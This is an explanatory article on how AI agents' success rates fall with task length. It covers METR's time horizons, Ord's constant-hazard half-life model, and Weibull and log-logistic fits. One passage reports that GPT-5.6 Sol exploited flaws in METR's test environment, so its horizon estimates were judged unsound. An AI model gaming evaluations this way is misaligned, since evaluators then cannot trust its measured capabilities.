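# Constant-Hazard and Half-Life Models of AI Agent Success by Task Length

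## How agents' success is measured against task length

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task of many steps on its own. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. An agent that almost always completes a five-minute coding task may only occasionally complete a five-hour one. Since 2025, researchers have looked for a formula that describes this decline, so that they can estimate how often an agent will succeed at untested task lengths, or how short a task must be before it is safe to rely on the agent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The agent's success rate then has a half-life, meaning that it halves each time the task length increases by a fixed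 amount. Other formulas let the risk per minute rise or fall as tasks get longer.

Most of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They gave the same tasks to people and agents, timed the people, counted how often the agents succeeded, and fitted a curve relating the agents' success rates to the people's completion times. They used the curve to find each agent's time horizon, the task length in human working time at which its predicted success rate is 50% (or 80%, or any other level).

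### The tasks and their human times

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six came from Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which consists of single steps of a developer's work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick out the shell script from four file names. METR wrote these tasks to put models from before 2023, such as GPT-2, on the same scale as later ones. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 varied tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. A person with the right background needs about 9 minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data between two formats after working out the rules from examples, and 8 hours to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. The other seven tasks, from RE-Bench,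 are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each.

In January 2026 METR replaced this suite, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 from HCAST and revised 53. The new suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 are eight hours or longer, up from 14. The choice of tasks can change the same model's measured horizon considerably. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

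The human time of a task, t, is usually measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, so successes in one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Failures were common on the longer tasks, and 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

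METR uses estimates, mostly from experts, for tasks without reliable human timings. It did this for 21 tasks in the original suite and now does it for most long tasks. In TH1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the long-task end of every success curve depends largely on estimates, and errors in them can change the curve's shape.

METR measures task length by the time taken by people it hires, who start each task with no prior context, as a freelancer or new employee would. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'.

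Under METR's definition, a long task must also be one coherent piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where METR publishes its measurements, gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. Debugging a complex system counts as one long task, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

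### From passes and failures to a time horizon

To test a model, METR combines it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. The agent then attempts every task several times, starting fresh each time, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task; METR now uses six. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them if necessary.

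Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Many tasks have a right answer, so they are easy to score this way. Others yield a score on a continuous scale, and for these METR sets a passing threshold at roughly human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human testers were also trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold counts as a failure, as does one that never starts.

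METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. In ordinary time the same curve is log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t), the success curve, is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes humans time t. The fit estimates h and β for each agent. h is the 50% time horizon, or T50, because at t = h the fraction in the formula equals 1 and S is one half. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

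In the formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β. Suppose an agent passes four runs in six on one-hour tasks and two in six on four-hour tasks. Its odds are 2 at one hour and 1/2 at four hours. Quadrupling the length divides the odds by four, so β is 1. The odds are 1 at two hours, which is therefore T50. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which occur at a quarter of that length, so T80 is 30 minutes. With real data, METR's program fits h and β to about a thousand runs at once, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

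The curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can lower its estimates for short ones. If the same agent improves from two passes in six to three on four-hour tasks, and its results on one-hour tasks stay the same, its T50 doubles to four hours. But the curve through the two points is now flatter (β is 0.5), so its T80 drops from 30 minutes to 15, although the agent has not become worse at anything. One of the paper's main authors later acknowledged this effect in a note for METR, and wrote that a more flexible curve would be better for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

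Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted such a curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. They dropped the assumption that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises almost as METR assumes. On their account, it is much easier for a model to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons remain usable as a rough scale, but the log-logistic curve is smooth partly because of its formula.

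A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. It is often misread as the time an agent can work alone, which is incorrect according to METR's tracking page. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they often write in one go what a person writes in stages. An agent with a two-hour horizon could run for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and one with a ten-minute horizon could run all night.

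### Where horizons stand

In METR's TH1.1 figures of January 2026, the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from just under 3 hours to just over 12. A correction in March changed METR's measurements somewhat. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 hours to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the upper bound is so loose because METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

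METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with an estimated time horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so one more success raises the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. Once an agent passes most of those tasks, the data no longer show where its success rate falls, and the estimated horizon depends on the shape of the fitted formula beyond the data.

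Cheating also complicates measurement. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. The Decoder reports estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how the runs in which it cheated are treated. METR does not consider any of the estimates a sound measurement.

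METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents new evidence on public models. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week-long figure is second-hand and comes from a changed set of tasks, so it is safer to treat it as a sign that the frontier has moved well past 16 hours than to compare it directly with the TH1.1 numbers.

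These figures don't show how long a job an office can hand to an agent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, examines data from OpenAI and Google on agents doing their own staff's work. It finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. (Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.) Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks is about 4 hours. Some of the gap must arise because insiders do the same work faster than outsiders, by up to a factor of ten in Naam's estimate. That can't explain all of the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps he calculates against METR-style horizons, which he projects from a general index of AI capability. The projection is his weakest step, but even the direct comparison with Mythos Preview gives a gap of at least 15 times. The messiness of real work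 is a likely reason for the rest, since Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

The half-life model takes its terms from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. If a café buys 1,000 glasses and 1% of those still in use break each week, 990 remain after one week, about 980 after two, and about 500 after 69. The survival curve, S(t), shows the share still intact at time t. The hazard rate is the chance that a glass breaks in the coming week, given that it has lasted until now. It is written −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which the curve falls as a fraction of what is left.

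The café's hazard rate stays at 1% a week because an old glass is no easier to drop than a new one. A constant hazard always produces a half-life, which here is 69 weeks, so about 250 glasses remain after a second 69 weeks. The hazard rises for car tyres, because wear makes failure more likely with every mile, and falls for seedlings, which are most at risk in their first weeks and fairly safe once they have taken root.

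For agents, human time replaces age and failure replaces breakage. The success curve S(t) becomes a survival curve, and its hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time, given no failure so far. But METR's data don't record when each failure happened. For every run, they contain the task, its human time, and whether the agent passed. This is like the café owner inspecting each glass once, on a date fixed in advance, and noting only whether it was whole. Statisticians call such records current status data. They can still yield a survival curve, provided that the glasses inspected early and those inspected late are of the same kind.

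The success rates at one hour and four hours come from different tasks, and no one has observed the first hour of the four-hour tasks. Anyone who reads the drop between the two rates as failures that happen after the first hour is assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task (the prefix assumption).

An agent's failure doesn't have to happen at a particular minute. An agent can make a mistake and repair it, and newer models seem to do so more often. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they attributed 12 of 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. An agent can also misread the instructions in its first step, work competently for the rest of the run, and fail only when the scoring program checks the result. A hazard rate per minute calculated from METR's data alone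 therefore describes how success changes between shorter and longer tasks. Using it to describe what happens during a task requires the prefix assumption.

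## The constant-hazard model and the half-life it gives each agent

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the constant-hazard model in May 2025. His paper, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, appeared two months after METR's first horizon figures and tries to explain something odd about them. An agent may manage 8-hour tasks and fail at 16-hour ones, yet a 16-hour task looks like one 8-hour task after another. Ord's answer is that a task twice as long exposes the agent to the same risk per minute for twice as long. The success curve is then

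S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where the 50% horizon h is also the half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

### Two derivations

Suppose a task is a string of subtasks that each take a person five minutes. The agent has a 95% chance of completing each one and must complete them all. If the outcome of one subtask doesn't affect the chance of completing another, the chances multiply. A one-hour task has 12 subtasks, so the agent completes it with probability 0.95^12, or 54%, and a two-hour task with probability 29%. The chance of success falls to one half after about 13.5 subtasks, which gives a half-life of 68 minutes.

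If each subtask takes d minutes and the agent completes it with probability p, a task of t minutes has t/d subtasks, and the agent completes them all with probability S(t) = p^(t/d). The half-life h is the task length at which this probability is one half, so p^(h/d) = 1/2. Raising both sides to the power t/h gives p^(t/d) = 2^(−t/h), which is Ord's curve.

Real tasks don't come in equal five-minute pieces, so Ord also gives an argument that works for any division. He requires the chance of success to depend only on the total human time. It must come out the same for one 60-minute task, for six 10-minute subtasks, and for a 20-minute subtask followed by forty 1-minute ones. Since the agent has to get through every piece, this means that for any two lengths a and b

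S(a + b) = S(a) · S(b)

Setting a equal to b gives S(2a) = S(a)². Similarly, a task n times as long has the nth power of the original success rate, and a task 1/n as long has the nth root. Since S(h) = 1/2, a task of length (m/n)h therefore has a success rate of 2^(−m/n). The success rate never rises as tasks get longer, so the same formula must hold between these points, giving S(t) = 2^(−t/h) for every task length t.

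The second argument doesn't need equal pieces, but it still assumes that ten minutes of human time carry the same risk wherever they fall in a task. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk by Ududec, shows why this assumption matters more than independence. Ududec splits a task into necessary steps and multiplies together the probabilities that the model does each step well enough, given that it did all the earlier ones well enough. The product is the chance of success, whether or not the steps are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each step adds its own amount of risk. The success curve is exponential if this sum grows in proportion to the length of the task. Ududec's own fit to METR's data lets the sum grow as some other power of length, and Ord's model is the special case in which the power is 1.

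The constant-hazard assumption is less obvious for the coherent tasks that METR uses than for a string of separate problems, where the chances of success multiply almost by definition. On Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of completing a coherent ten-hour project as of solving ten unrelated one-hour problems without a failure. This may be true, but it needs to be tested against data.

### An agent without memory

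The exponential is the only memoryless survival curve, meaning that the chance of surviving the next hour doesn't depend on how many hours have already passed. If an agent with a one-hour half-life has completed the first five hours of a six-hour task without failing, its chance of finishing is S(6)/S(5), or one half. This is the same as its chance of completing a new one-hour task.

Ord remarks that a constant hazard would be surprising in something that reasons. One would expect an agent to become less likely to fail as it learns its way around a codebase, or more likely to fail as old output clutters its context. A constant hazard means that neither happens or that the two effects cancel out.

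With a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares the success probability, because the agent has the same chance of getting through the second half as the first. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is too low for it to count as able to do a two-day task. Squaring lowers a success rate near 100% much less than one in the middle. An agent that completes 90% of half-hour tasks would complete 81% of one-hour tasks, 43% of four-hour tasks and 19% of eight-hour tasks.

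### The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S(T_p) equal to p and solve for the length:

T_p = h · log2(1/p)

Since log2(1/0.8) is 0.32, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, which is the half-life. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three equal stretches has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing all three. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the half-life.

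Ord tried the formula on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the longest 80% horizon in the first version of METR's paper. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, from which the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the measurements are.

The check is weaker than it looks because METR read both horizons off the same log-logistic curve, so it compares two formulas rather than directly counting passes on 15-minute tasks. On METR's curve, a ratio of one quarter means a slope β of 1, and a ratio of 0.32 would have required a slope of about 1.2. The check also covers only one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across agents, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while Ord's formula makes it 3.1 times shorter. Independent noise would put some agents on each side of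 3.1, but the agents all attempted the same tasks, so an unusual set of tasks could have pushed all the ratios in one direction.

### Why all horizons lengthen at the same pace

In the first version of METR's paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ududec calls this match one of the puzzles in METR's data, because one might expect slower progress on the more demanding 80% standard.

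If the hazard is constant, its rate is 0.693 divided by the half-life, or about 1.2% a minute for an agent with a one-hour half-life. The horizon for a given success rate is a fixed number divided by the hazard rate, and that number stays the same as agents improve. If the hazard halves every seven months, every horizon therefore doubles every seven months. The horizons also double together at the faster pace of more recent models. The model predicts that the 80% horizon must grow 3.1-fold to reach the present 50% horizon, which takes 1.6 doublings, or a little under a year at the seven-month pace.

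*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers an explanation, based on errors per step, for why the hazard should halve at regular intervals. At a fixed success rate, the number of steps an agent can manage is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the half-life from 34 steps to 69. Error rates typically fall as a power of the computing used in training, so if that computing grows exponentially, errors shrink exponentially and horizons lengthen exponentially.

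Equal doubling times are still poor evidence for a constant hazard, because METR's curve can also produce them if h grows and the slope stays the same. The match between 212 and 213 days suggests that the success curve has kept its shape as models improved, but it doesn't show what that shape is. In the web version of the paper, Ord adds that dividing the hazard by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve, but this is true for a constant hazard and not in general. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, halving the hazard at every point triples the 50% horizon but multiplies the 80% horizon by only 2.25.

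### From the curve to its cause

Ord takes the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many sequential subtasks, all of which the agent must complete, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presents this as a suggestion, and the same curve could arise in several other ways.

The inference about recovery is the weaker one. A mistake that the agent repairs doesn't count as a failure, so a steady hazard requires only that unrepaired mistakes arrive at a steady rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model with three states. At each step, a clean run may pick up an error, and a run with an error may return to clean or fail for good. The paper's illustrative values are a 3% chance of picking up an error and a 5% chance that an existing error becomes fatal. These values imply that an agent that never repairs errors ends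 up failing at about 3% a step. If it has a 20% chance of repairing an error at each step, the rate settles at about 0.5%. Both rates are constant once a run has been going for a while, so both agents have nearly exponential curves. Recovery raises the half-life from about 23 steps to well over 100, but has far less effect on the shape of the curve.

Agents do recover from errors, though an error makes further errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall and 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may reflect harder tasks, since failed edits don't occur at random. Other failures are hard to describe as one failed step in a sequence. Kwa and colleagues attributed half of the failed o1 runs they read to the agent abandoning the task too early, often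 by submitting an answer before it had looked at all the relevant files. A fixed chance of giving up at each step would also produce a half-life.

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, keeps the idea of subtasks but does not tie failure to elapsed time. The paper treats human time as a rough count of the moderately difficult things a task requires. Longer tasks draw more of these requirements from a large pool, of which the agent can meet, say, 98%. Its success rate on tasks with n requirements is then 0.98^n, which falls to about one half at 34 requirements. The hazard rate is the share of the pool the agent cannot yet meet.

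In the pure form of this account, success depends only on whether the agent has all the skills a task requires, so every attempt at the same task gives the same result. The exponential curve arises because longer tasks are more likely to contain something the agent can't do. Sourbut allows for borderline subtasks that an agent manages on some attempts, so failures could come from any mix of missing skills and random slips. METR's success curve looks the same in either case, but the practical difference is large because another attempt may get past a slip but won't supply a missing skill. Sourbut also doubts that requirements build up evenly with task length. Long tasks may repeat similar work or offer alternative routes, which would make them easier per hour, while the need for an overall plan would make them harder.

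An exponential curve can appear even when a chain of steps seems to describe the work poorly. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same formula to mathematical programming problems, measuring length by human time. Many of these problems depend on finding one correct mathematical reduction and often don't require a long, error-free derivation. The paper nevertheless reports that real models come close to the exponential. If the curve fits such problems, a good fit on METR's tasks is weak evidence that chained subtasks are the cause.

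*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by a co-author of METR's paper, includes random failures at each step as part of the explanation. It also suggests that long tasks may demand more judgement, more specialised knowledge, and better management of time and computing resources. They may also take the agent outside the conditions it was trained in, where it can start to imitate its own earlier errors, which would make the hazard rise during a run. The overall curve could still be close to exponential if METR's longer tasks were easier per minute, which would offset the rising hazard. The post also argues against treating human time as proportional to an agent's steps, and notes that agents have different horizons in different fields, which random step failures alone don't explain.

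So a half-life describes an agent on a particular kind of task, and one agent may have many half-lives. In the controlled tests of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the kind of task appeared to matter almost as much as the model's ability. Among the paper's three families of streaming tasks, success fell fastest in the one where a single misapplied edit early in the task ruins every later step. Ord's explanation assumes this structure, and the tests suggest that tasks have it to very different degrees.

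Ord also suggested using the constant hazard as a baseline from which to measure departures, and this use has held up better than the causal explanation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors at each step "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with results from 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long. It passed 22.2%, and the paper interprets such shortfalls as a sign that agents persist in their errors. But the average pass rate across all ten models was higher than predicted. It was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, where the formula applied to the average would give about 34%. Whether agents do better or worse than a constant hazard predicts seems to depend on the model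 and the tasks.

### How much Ord claimed

Ord claimed only that a roughly constant hazard seems to fit METR's tasks, and that the data gave no good reason to assume the hazard systematically rises or falls. He left open whether the pattern would hold on other task suites.

He judged the fit by eye, drawing exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. He found that they matched the data better than METR's curves for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, needing one number per agent where the log-logistic needs two. That is a fair reason to choose between curves that fit equally well, but it is hard to tell from METR's charts whether these do, because both curves are S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale. For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a log-logistic slope of 1, the exponential gives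 84% success at 15 minutes and the log-logistic gives 80%, a gap that is easy to miss. At four hours, the exponential gives 6% and the log-logistic 20%.

Ord therefore called for a formal statistical comparison of the two curves, and for a similar comparison of agents with people, whose success seemed to fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. He also noted that a suite of tasks with different hazards would show a falling hazard overall even if each task's hazard were constant. In February 2026, after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all.

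## How well exponential, log-logistic and Weibull curves fit agent data

The Weibull curve, which changed Ord's mind, is the next simplest curve in survival analysis after the exponential. It adds a second parameter, the shape κ, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall as tasks get longer:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

At t = h the exponent is −1 for any κ, so h is still the 50% horizon. The hazard rate is

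0.693 · (κ/h) · (t/h)^(κ−1)

When κ is 1, the last factor equals 1 at every length, so the hazard stays at 0.693/h and the curve is Ord's exponential. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer. At κ = 0.6, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for car tyres.

METR's log-logistic curve can also have a falling hazard. The hazard falls throughout if the curve's slope β is 1 or less, and rises at first and then falls if β is above 1.

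### Three curves with the same horizon

The table shows the chance that an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours succeeds at other task lengths under each curve. With a slope β of 0.83, the log-logistic curve falls exactly as steeply as the Weibull curve where both pass through 50%. This happens whenever β is about 1.39 times the Weibull shape parameter κ.

| Task length | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
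|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 64 hours | under 0.01% | 3% | 9% |

If either the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is right, the exponential overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. The Weibull and log-logistic columns stay within 4 percentage points of each other for tasks of up to 16 hours. They differ by a factor of three or more at 64 hours, but METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

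A 4-point gap is too small to detect with so few long tasks. If an agent solves about 20% of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and gets the same result every time it repeats a task, its success rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The 14-point gap between the exponential and the Weibull at 16 hours is about twice that standard error. METR's data should offer some evidence about whether the hazard is constant, but very little about whether the Weibull or the log-logistic is the better alternative.

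### Hamilton's Weibull fits

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's data in a blog post of 23 January, *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The paradox is that blue whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because they evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models similarly become less likely to fail the longer they work.

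The estimated κ was below 1 for every model tested. Hamilton estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which draws many random samples with replacement from the original results and refits the curve to each. Resampling individual results and resampling whole tasks gave similar intervals. He also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the agents' curves together so that a few noisy results distort any one curve less.

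More capable models had lower hazards overall, but κ showed no clear link with model size or accuracy. By this measure, progress has stretched the success curve to longer tasks without changing its shape. Hamilton found this odd and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it, because the fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data and the older models failed so early that there was little to fit. He thought the GPT-2 estimate was probably meaningless.

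To compare the Weibull with the log-logistic, Hamilton used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a curve for fitting well and penalises it for each parameter:

BIC = p · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here p is the number of parameters, n the number of observations, and L the probability of the observed results under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. The Weibull scored better for seven language models and the log-logistic for the other seven, while the log-logistic scored slightly better in the hierarchical version. Both curves have two parameters and so receive the same penalty, which means that the better-scoring curve for each model is the one that made the observed results more probable.

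Hamilton still finds the Weibull more natural for agents. He thinks the log-logistic makes failure too rare on very short tasks, since even good systems make occasional random errors. This argument does not come from the data, and he says the true process is probably more complicated than either curve.

Hamilton's text puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, while Ord says the estimates cluster around 0.6. The difference matters for long tasks. An agent with a 4-hour horizon completes 20% of 16-hour tasks if κ is 0.6, but only 9% if κ is 0.9, which is close to the exponential's 6%.

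Hamilton's and Ord's descriptions may differ because METR changed its tasks. Hamilton wrote his post a few days before METR released TH1.1, then reran his charts on the new data on 3 February. Ord wrote about the new charts the next day. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports log-logistic slopes on both suites for four leading models (o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). Dividing the slopes by 1.39 gives rough values of κ, from 0.64 to 0.80 on the old suite and from 0.57 to 0.65 on the new one. So Hamilton's range may describe the old data and Ord's figure the new. Since the models were the same on both suites, the change suggests that κ depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

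Zhao's slopes also show that two similar curves can imply different hazards. GPT-5's slope on the old suite is 1.11. On a log-logistic curve with that slope, the hazard rises up to a task length of about 17 minutes, then falls. The corresponding Weibull has a κ of 0.80, so its hazard falls from the start. Hamilton found the two curves tied on BIC, which gives no reason to prefer a rising hazard on short tasks to a falling one.

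### Why Ord withdrew the constant hazard

Ord had treated a constant hazard as the default, pending evidence against it. The estimates of κ convinced him otherwise because they were below 1 for every model, each by a statistically significant margin. If the hazard were constant, random errors should have put some of the estimates above 1. A better fit from the Weibull wouldn't have been enough to convince him. The exponential is a Weibull with κ fixed at 1, so letting κ vary can only improve the fit, even if the improvement comes from noise.

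The models all attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the significance of each estimate. Each model's interval is based on resampling tasks, which accounts only partly for the chance that the mix of tasks is unusual, because many of METR's tasks belong to families of close variants. The evidence is still good enough to reject the exponential as a description of METR's success rates.

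Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was unremarkable, which a flatter curve would explain. Its κ turned out to be similar to that of other models. Ord wrote that he was puzzled and that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

Ord now recommends the Weibull over the exponential for estimating success far from the 50% horizon. He also slightly prefers it to the log-logistic because he finds it more plausible, although the two give very different estimates of the 99% horizon. The title of his post says that hazard rates decline as a task goes on, but a κ below 1 doesn't by itself show that this happens within any single task.

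### METR's correction and what flattens the curves

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting program. The program was supposed to choose the h and β that made the observed results most probable, but it also applied a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to keep a curve from fitting noise, but there was no good reason to use one here.

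METR (2026) describes the error in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The penalty flattened the fitted curves, which pushed their 50% points away from the middle of the data. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The penalty also shortened 80% horizons for all models. The correction on 3 March cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error also means that METR's earlier slopes were slightly too low, and that the penalty caused part of the gap between its old 80% horizons and Ord's formula. The gap doesn't disappear, since Zhao's slopes for leading models, fitted with separate code, are still well below the 1.39 that would match an exponential.

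Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curves. The log-logistic makes such failures extremely unlikely for a strong model, so when they happen, the fit can only accommodate them by lowering the slope, β. To test how much this matters, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Those horizons imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

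Suppose an agent has a constant hazard but also fails 1% of all tasks, however short, because it misreads an instruction or runs into a faulty environment. A Weibull curve fitted to its results would tend to have a κ below 1, which implies a falling hazard, because the curve can only fit those failures as a high risk in the first few seconds. METR tried a ceiling of 99.5% on the log-logistic curve to allow for such errors. Putting a ceiling on the exponential would show how much of the apparent fall in hazard comes from failures unrelated to task length.

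Errors in the human times also make the fitted curve fall more gradually than it would with accurate lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If some tasks listed at one hour really take 20 minutes and others three hours, the success rate at "one hour" is an average over easier and harder tasks.

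METR estimated the size of this effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustment cut the Weibull's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. These figures imply that κ rises from about 0.50 to about 0.66.

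By METR's best guess, noisy task lengths explain some, but not most, of the gap between κ and 1. This guess is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the model's 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

### Scoring the curves on tasks they haven't seen

METR also scored its alternative curves on results left out of the fit, because a curve can fit its own data well and still predict badly. Its tasks fall into about 80 families, each with between 1 and 20 similar tasks. For each AI model, METR removed one family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the removed tasks. If METR had removed single tasks instead, a curve could have done well on a task just because it had been fitted to a near-copy.

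METR measured the errors using the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates, and using the log score. The log score depends on the probability that the curve assigned to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

A log-logistic with a single slope shared by all models scored best on both measures. The Weibull, the ordinary log-logistic and a flexible curve that follows local averages came next, with about equal scores. The tie Hamilton found on BIC between the Weibull and the log-logistic therefore also holds on unseen tasks.

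METR came to use a shared slope after correcting its earlier mistake of pulling slopes towards zero. It tried pulling them towards their average instead, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were the same. This fits Hamilton's finding that κ has no clear link with capability. Much of the variation in fitted slopes seems to be noise, perhaps including the low κ for Claude Opus 4.6.

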